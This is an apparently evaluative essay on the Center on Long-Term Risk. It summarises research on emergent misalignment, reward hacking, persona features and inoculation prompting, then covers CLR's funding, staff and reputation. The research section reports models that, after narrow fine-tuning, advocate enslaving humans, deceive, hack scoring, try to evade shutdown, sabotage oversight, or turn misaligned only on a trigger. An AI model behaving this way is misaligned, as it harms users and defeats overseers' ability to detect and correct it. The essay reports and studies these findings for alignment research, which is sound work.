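The best-known experiment came out the same month, so it was under way before CLR settled on a direction. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and five colleagues gave finished language models further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the main test questions before this training, but gave them about 20% of the time afterwards. A later version in *Nature*, which CLR also lists among its research, puts the rate at up to 50% in some cases.

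Control models trained on similar but secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone was not the cause. Flawed code also did not have this effect when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant's intentions. Models trained to accept harmful requests also behaved differently from the insecure-code models. In another test, the researchers put flawed code only in examples that contained a trigger, and the resulting models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

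Betley and the senior author, Owain Evans, work at Truthful AI, the research group that led the project. Warncke was the author from CLR. Taylor (2025), in *Summer Update 2025*, calls Warncke "a lead author", while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes CLR's part as a collaboration. Tan joined CLR only that June, as a summer fellow, so Tan's share of the work doesn't count as CLR's.

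Mia Taylor, then CLR's interim research director, was first author of a follow-up, *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), with Betley, Evans and two others. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. In one example, the user requests a glossary of financial terms and says that more terms will earn a better score, and the answer pads the list with near-synonyms such as "equity" and "company equity". The team trained four models on over a thousand short, harmless examples of this kind. The models then hacked new tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies of dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Taylor's team called these results preliminary evidence because the tasks were artificial.

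Anders Woodruff, another summer fellow, found that training data can make a model misaligned even if it contains no misconduct. After Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, 15.9% of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned.

OpenAI's researchers soon looked for the cause inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. They identified ten features, out of 2.1 million, that strongly controlled misalignment. One, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening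 it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

This is good evidence for CLR's view that personas drive generalisation, and academics have since found similar features in other models. It is less clear how often ordinary training would cause the problem. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training models on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on the same content turned into artificial questions and answers did. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not produce broad misalignment.

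### Inoculation prompting

CLR's own team led the next project, on preventing such side effects. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and dropping the request afterwards.

One of their training examples is a school maths problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer is correct but written in Spanish and in capitals, ending with a total of 72 "CLIPS EN TOTAL EN ABRIL Y MAYO". A model trained on many such examples learns to write both in Spanish and in capitals. To teach only the capitals, the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the question and leave the question and answer unchanged. The instruction already makes a Spanish answer likely, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its default language.

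They ran a version of this test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When they then asked the models simply to be helpful and concise, the one inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 75% of the time and never in ordinary Spanish. The one inoculated against capitals answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. The method was sensitive to wording. Without the request to be concise, the model inoculated against Spanish answered in capitalised English 35% of the time.

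To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. This almost eliminated broad misalignment from training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes, though the models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned no bad behaviour did not have this effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* separately found that strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models.

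Tan ran most of the experiments and did most of the writing, and six of the seven authors gave CLR as an affiliation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and described it in *Inoculation Prompting*. They used it to teach models to solve coding problems without learning to cheat on the tests. According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they released their papers together under the name Tan's group had proposed. The technique would therefore have appeared at about the same time without CLR, although its use against emergent misalignment might have taken longer.

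Anthropic went on to use inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its frontier models, according to a company paper cited in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for the finding that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. This is the clearest case of a method that CLR helped develop reaching a major AI company's production training, although Anthropic could also draw on its own fellows' version.

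### Limits that emerged in 2026

CLR itself produced useful criticism of inoculation. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Maxime Riché and Warncke pointed out that a model may tie everything it learns to any sentence that appears throughout its training data. Removing the sentence would then weaken good and bad traits alike, and a researcher might mistake this for successful inoculation.

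Riché and Warncke checked this in seven experimental setups by replacing inoculation prompts with irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In most setups, at least one irrelevant sentence suppressed some trait, and in a few experiments the effect was as large as that of a real inoculation prompt. Real inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too. Using thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait, but it often let the unwanted one return, and with insecure code it removed the protection entirely. Riché and Warncke still think the earlier results point in the right direction. Their own evidence is limited because they used weaker models and only one training run for each data point.

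The larger worry is that inoculation hides bad behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues, whose team included Tan, trained GPT-4.1 on false answers with an instruction to give obviously wrong ones. Without any instruction, the trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the training instruction, it gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and even with a harmless instruction to give obvious answers, it did so 2.4% of the time. Training on a model's own outputs, or including its reasoning, generally reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's production training probably has both features, so its models may be less affected, but good results on standard tests would not prove that they are.

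Later work by others supports this concern. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the suppressed behaviour returns most strongly after prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, though the evidence is correlational. Inoculation also does little to teach a model what to do instead. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models that had learned not to agree with a user's false claim still rarely gave the right answer.

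CLR has tried to fix the flaws in inoculation prompting. Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained one adapter to produce the bad trait, held it fixed while a second adapter learned the real task, and then discarded the first. This works even for behaviour that a prompt cannot elicit, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also lost more of the wanted trait. Across nine setups, the adapters gave the best average trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, but the uncertainty was too large to show how much better they were. In another CLR project, from August 2026, researchers left the instruction out of clearly safe examples. When these examples were 5% of the data and were repeated until they made up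 a quarter of the training examples, leakage fell to the level of a model trained on clean data.

### Whether this is influence on s-risks

CLR partly met its 2025 goal. It chose a subject that OpenAI and Anthropic both took up, and its researchers named inoculation prompting and produced much of the early evidence for it. But Truthful AI has the stronger claim to leadership on emergent misalignment, and would probably have found it without CLR, perhaps somewhat later.

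People can take up this work without worrying about s-risks. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to stop a coding assistant from praising tyrants or cheating on tests. Even Taylor, who led the reward-hacking study while at CLR, does not hold suffering-focused ethics. Some of the work also has no obvious connection with astronomical suffering, CLR's original concern. A 2026 study led by Truthful AI, with contributions from Warncke, found a real fault in Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser. The model gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI.

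CLR appears to have chosen to study harmful personas partly because others would find the work useful. It argues that preventing malicious personas reduces the risk of extinction as well as s-risks, and its 2025 plan treated reputation and contacts as benefits in themselves. This strategy is reasonable, but its value for s-risks depends on how CLR uses the access it gains, because companies can adopt inoculation without giving any more thought to outcomes worse than extinction.

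The experiments also measure something broader than cruelty. Wang and colleagues, for example, count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, which includes advice to rob a bank. An s-risk from malevolence would need something more specific and lasting, such as a willingness to give up other goals to hurt someone. CLR has studied this more directly by asking whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. In these games one player's gain is always another's loss, so a model could learn to value the other player's loss for its own sake. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded this work, but CLR had not published it by the end of 2025.

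Even a good understanding of today's personas may not apply to much more powerful systems. CLR concedes that heavy reinforcement learning could produce AIs whose behaviour depends on their goals and very little on their character, or whose personas are too alien for human intuition to help. It calls the research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble current ones, and says it doesn't know of anything else it could study today that would be much more likely to apply.

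In its summer 2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced that it would narrow the research to malevolent personas. The traits it now names, spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, are much closer to what Althaus and Baumann feared in human leaders. AI companies have less commercial reason to study these traits than to study reward hacking, so progress on them would be easier to credit to CLR.

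## CLR's size, output and funding, and how outsiders judge it

CLR has had a small staff and an uncertain income. It reports spending nothing in 2013 and 28,422 US dollars in 2014. By late 2020 it employed the equivalent of about ten full-time people. That year it hired six people for its research team, including Emery Cooper, Daniel Kokotajlo and Julian Stastny, but lost its director, Jonas Vollmer, and its chief operating officer.

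### Money and staff

At the end of 2022 CLR ran short of money, which it blamed on unnamed "recent events" in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022). It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts, which stretched its reserves to six months. It asked donors for at least $750,000 to extend them to nine. On the EA Forum, CLR also set a main goal of $2.17 million, for twelve months of reserves, and a stretch goal of $3.18 million, for fifteen.

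These goals give a rough idea of CLR's spending. If $750,000 would pay for three more months, the reduced budget was about $250,000 a month, or $3 million a year. The two larger goals come to roughly $350,000 to $360,000 a month, which fits CLR's plan to use some of that money to reverse the cuts. For comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, about $2.15 million.

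CLR sought $400,000 for 2026, less than a full year's budget, to expand while keeping twelve months of reserves. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for its experiments, one researcher for strategy and a community coordinator, and to buy computing power.

CLR has also had trouble keeping its leaders. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Tristan Cook took over as managing director and Mia Taylor as research director. Taylor left that August, while Cook stayed and Niels Warncke led the experiments. After other departures in 2024 and 2025, CLR kept up its career calls and summer fellowship but put aside most of its wider community work.

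In a group this small, one person's absence can delay a whole line of work. When an operations employee left in 2022, CLR postponed security improvements and a review of its policies. Daniel Tan, who ran most of the inoculation experiments, has been on sabbatical with another alignment team since May 2026 and may stay there. CLR did gain a new researcher, Vili Kohonen, in June. Work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is especially short of people. In August 2026, CLR ran a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to find researchers to hire.

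### What the publication count leaves out

In August 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed 139 research outputs on its website, or roughly ten a year since 2013. These vary greatly in kind. The 2022 review, for example, highlighted ten pieces of work by CLR's researchers: a paper accepted by AAAI, a major AI conference; a workshop paper; a working paper; five posts or series of posts on the EA Forum, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum; and two pieces that were not yet public. CLR's share of the work varies too. Truthful AI led one of the five publications that CLR listed for the first half of 2026.

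A larger problem with the count is that CLR leaves much of its research unpublished, partly because it is cautious about publicizing s-risks and partly because of a backlog. In 2022, CLR's conflict researchers had not yet shared most of that year's work with its intended audience, and Cooper and Kokotajlo had accumulated many ideas that they had not written up. CLR admitted that it had been less successful at sharing its work than it would have liked.

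When CLR does not publish research, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has a good reason to withhold the work or whether the work is unfinished or unsuccessful. CLR conceded that its caution made an informative public review of its progress difficult. In 2025, it still kept private much of its research on when it would be safe to intervene against s-risks. That research would help outsiders judge the rest of CLR's work, because it examines how interventions such as SPIs might backfire.

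The backlog included much of CLR's work on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). ECL starts from the possibility that the universe contains many agents who reason much as we do. If we act in ways that are good by their values, that is evidence that they will act in ways that are good by ours, even though neither group can affect the other. We might therefore do best to pursue a compromise between everyone's values. CLR argues that this would make it more important for AI systems to cooperate with agents whose values differ from their own. The argument depends on a disputed view of rational choice, and it mostly fails under causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of one's actions.

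CLR's published work has not always found an audience either. Its 2022 series on when technical work could reduce conflict between advanced AIs got little engagement on the Alignment Forum. Cook's model of how likely a civilisation from Earth would be to meet aliens did better. S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilisations, cited it and called it "fascinating and complete". Cook had built the model mainly to inform CLR's priorities, since future AIs might come into conflict with aliens.

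### Where fellows and staff went

CLR's summer fellowship may have had more influence than many of its papers. In 2020, its first year, 67 people applied, and all 11 who received offers accepted. CLR credited the programme with at least four hires and two grants. CLR took nine fellows in 2022 but only four in 2025, despite record applications, because it wanted to keep its standards high and give each fellow enough supervision. In 2026 it took eight, of whom six worked on personas, one on SPIs and one on s-risk strategy.

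Former fellows have gone on to the Alignment Research Center, Redwood Research, Rethink Priorities and Longview Philanthropy. Some kept working on subjects close to CLR's. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a fellow in 2022, later wrote about SPIs with Caspar Oesterheld. Alan Chan, a fellow the same year, is second author on the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on risks from multiple AI systems. Michael Aird, a fellow in 2020, drew on the programme when he helped design a research fellowship at Rethink Priorities.

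CLR has also supported people through grants. In 2020, its fund paid for three junior researchers to build their skills. One was Anthony DiGiovanni, who now leads CLR's SPI research. Another, Johannes Treutlein, co-led the 2026 Truthful AI study to which Warncke contributed.

CLR's best-known former employee is Kokotajlo, who published a series on AI timelines while working there and left for OpenAI in 2022. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the US vice president read the scenario and took it seriously. Vollmer, CLR's former director, is the AI Futures Project's contact for donors. CLR gave Kokotajlo time to work on forecasting, but he wrote *AI 2027* years after leaving, so it would be an exaggeration to credit CLR with its success.

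The same doubt applies to the fellows. CLR accepted about one applicant in six in 2020, and people able to get in might well have found other work in AI safety. CLR said in 2022 that it had not systematically assessed how much difference it had made to their careers. Comparing their careers with those of strong applicants it rejected would help to show this.

CLR mostly measured participants' satisfaction. The 2022 fellows gave an average of 4.8 out of 5 when asked whether they were glad to have taken part. Participants in a 33-person retreat that October rated it about eight times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These answers are encouraging, but they come from people who had chosen to attend. CLR itself was more cautious, calling the growth of its community "modest" and guessing that, of more than 150 people it had spoken to, perhaps five to ten might become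 really valuable members.

### What a grant shows

CLR names four institutional donors: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Community Foundation Ireland, Macroscopic Ventures, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Macroscopic Ventures also funds other research on interactions between AI systems, and SFF gives grants on the advice of a changing group of recommenders. CLR also takes money from individuals, but it has relied on large grants. In 2020, a commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research did not cover CLR's costs, and CLR's reserves fell significantly. The minimum goal in the 2022 appeal was meant to give CLR time to win a grant from a large institution.

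A single funder's decision can make a large difference to CLR's finances. Open Philanthropy's $1 million grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation in 2019 would have covered about four months of CLR's spending in 2023, at the rate estimated above.

A grant is some evidence that a funder respects CLR's work, but it doesn't show that the funder agrees with CLR about s-risks. Some grants support a single project, such as those from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute for CLR's study of spitefulness, and a funder may want that project for its own reasons. Funders also don't always investigate thoroughly before making a grant. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender three times, wrote that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

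A funding shortfall is also weak evidence against CLR, because a funder may turn down an organisation it thinks well of. Mowshowitz says SFF had more good applications in 2024 and 2025 than it could support.

### What outsiders have concluded

Few outsiders have assessed CLR as a whole. Larks compared AI safety organisations for donors every year until 2021, based on their research and budgets. Larks called CLR's suffering-focused ethics "quite misguided" but thought that CLR approached it thoughtfully, which is a judgement of CLR's values more than its results. Nuño Sempere evaluated longtermist organisations in 2021 but mostly skipped those that Larks covered. No later reviewer has continued Larks's yearly comparison.

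Other writers have classified CLR without really judging it. In 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland listed it under foundational game theory and estimated its staff at five to ten. That label covered only part of CLR's work that year, which also included ECL, AI forecasting and early tests of language models.

By 2025, CLR's reputation had moved towards its newer research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists CLR under "Character training and persona steering", alongside Truthful AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The entry on theory for aligning multiple AIs does not list CLR, but it does list Cooper, Oesterheld and Sauerberg, who all have past ties to CLR. Arb Research estimated that about ten full-time equivalents worked on such theory, compared with 10 to 50 on emergent misalignment. A few CLR researchers could therefore be a large part of the field working on this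 theory but only a small part of the one working on emergent misalignment.

The reviewers noticed CLR's persona research in their survey of the field but gave no opinion of its quality. They spent only about two hours on each entry and warned that an omission was not strong evidence against a paper or researcher. They also excluded strategy and relied on public information, which rules out much of CLR's work. Coefficient Giving, one of CLR's funders, paid for the review.

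Mowshowitz's guide for donors does not list CLR, though it includes Conitzer's game theory laboratory with his lowest confidence rating, which he still described as high praise. CLR's absence is hard to interpret, because Mowshowitz said an organisation might be missing because he did not know enough about it, because it had asked not to appear, or because he considered it a poor choice for extra donations.

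Most of the detailed accounts of CLR's impact therefore come from CLR. In 2020 it assessed itself by asking its staff a set of "deliberately vague performance questions". It planned to improve on this by asking outside experts to judge the quality and impact of its work, perhaps through surveys, interviews and close study of particular papers. In 2022 CLR said its evaluation methods included surveys and interviews about its larger community and operations projects, submissions to journals and conferences, and outside researchers' comments on drafts. It did not mention an outside assessment of its overall impact. Its board provided some accountability, but the five members that year included Vollmer and Max Daniel, who had both worked for the organisation.

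CLR's reviews are still useful, partly because they report disappointments such as the ignored series on AI conflict. The 2022 appeal also included four testimonials. Kokotajlo wrote that the best thinking on s-risks and AI cooperation happened at CLR, and Aird praised the fellowship, but both had worked there. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said he had learned a lot from CLR's research.

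Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, was much less enthusiastic. He was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job, but said only that CLR seemed to "occasionally make small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he considered "obvious dead-ends", which he did not name. His opinion is probably the most informative of the four, because he led another organisation and because CLR printed it in an appeal for money even though it was lukewarm. However, he was writing in 2022, before CLR's work on inoculation prompting and emergent misalignment.
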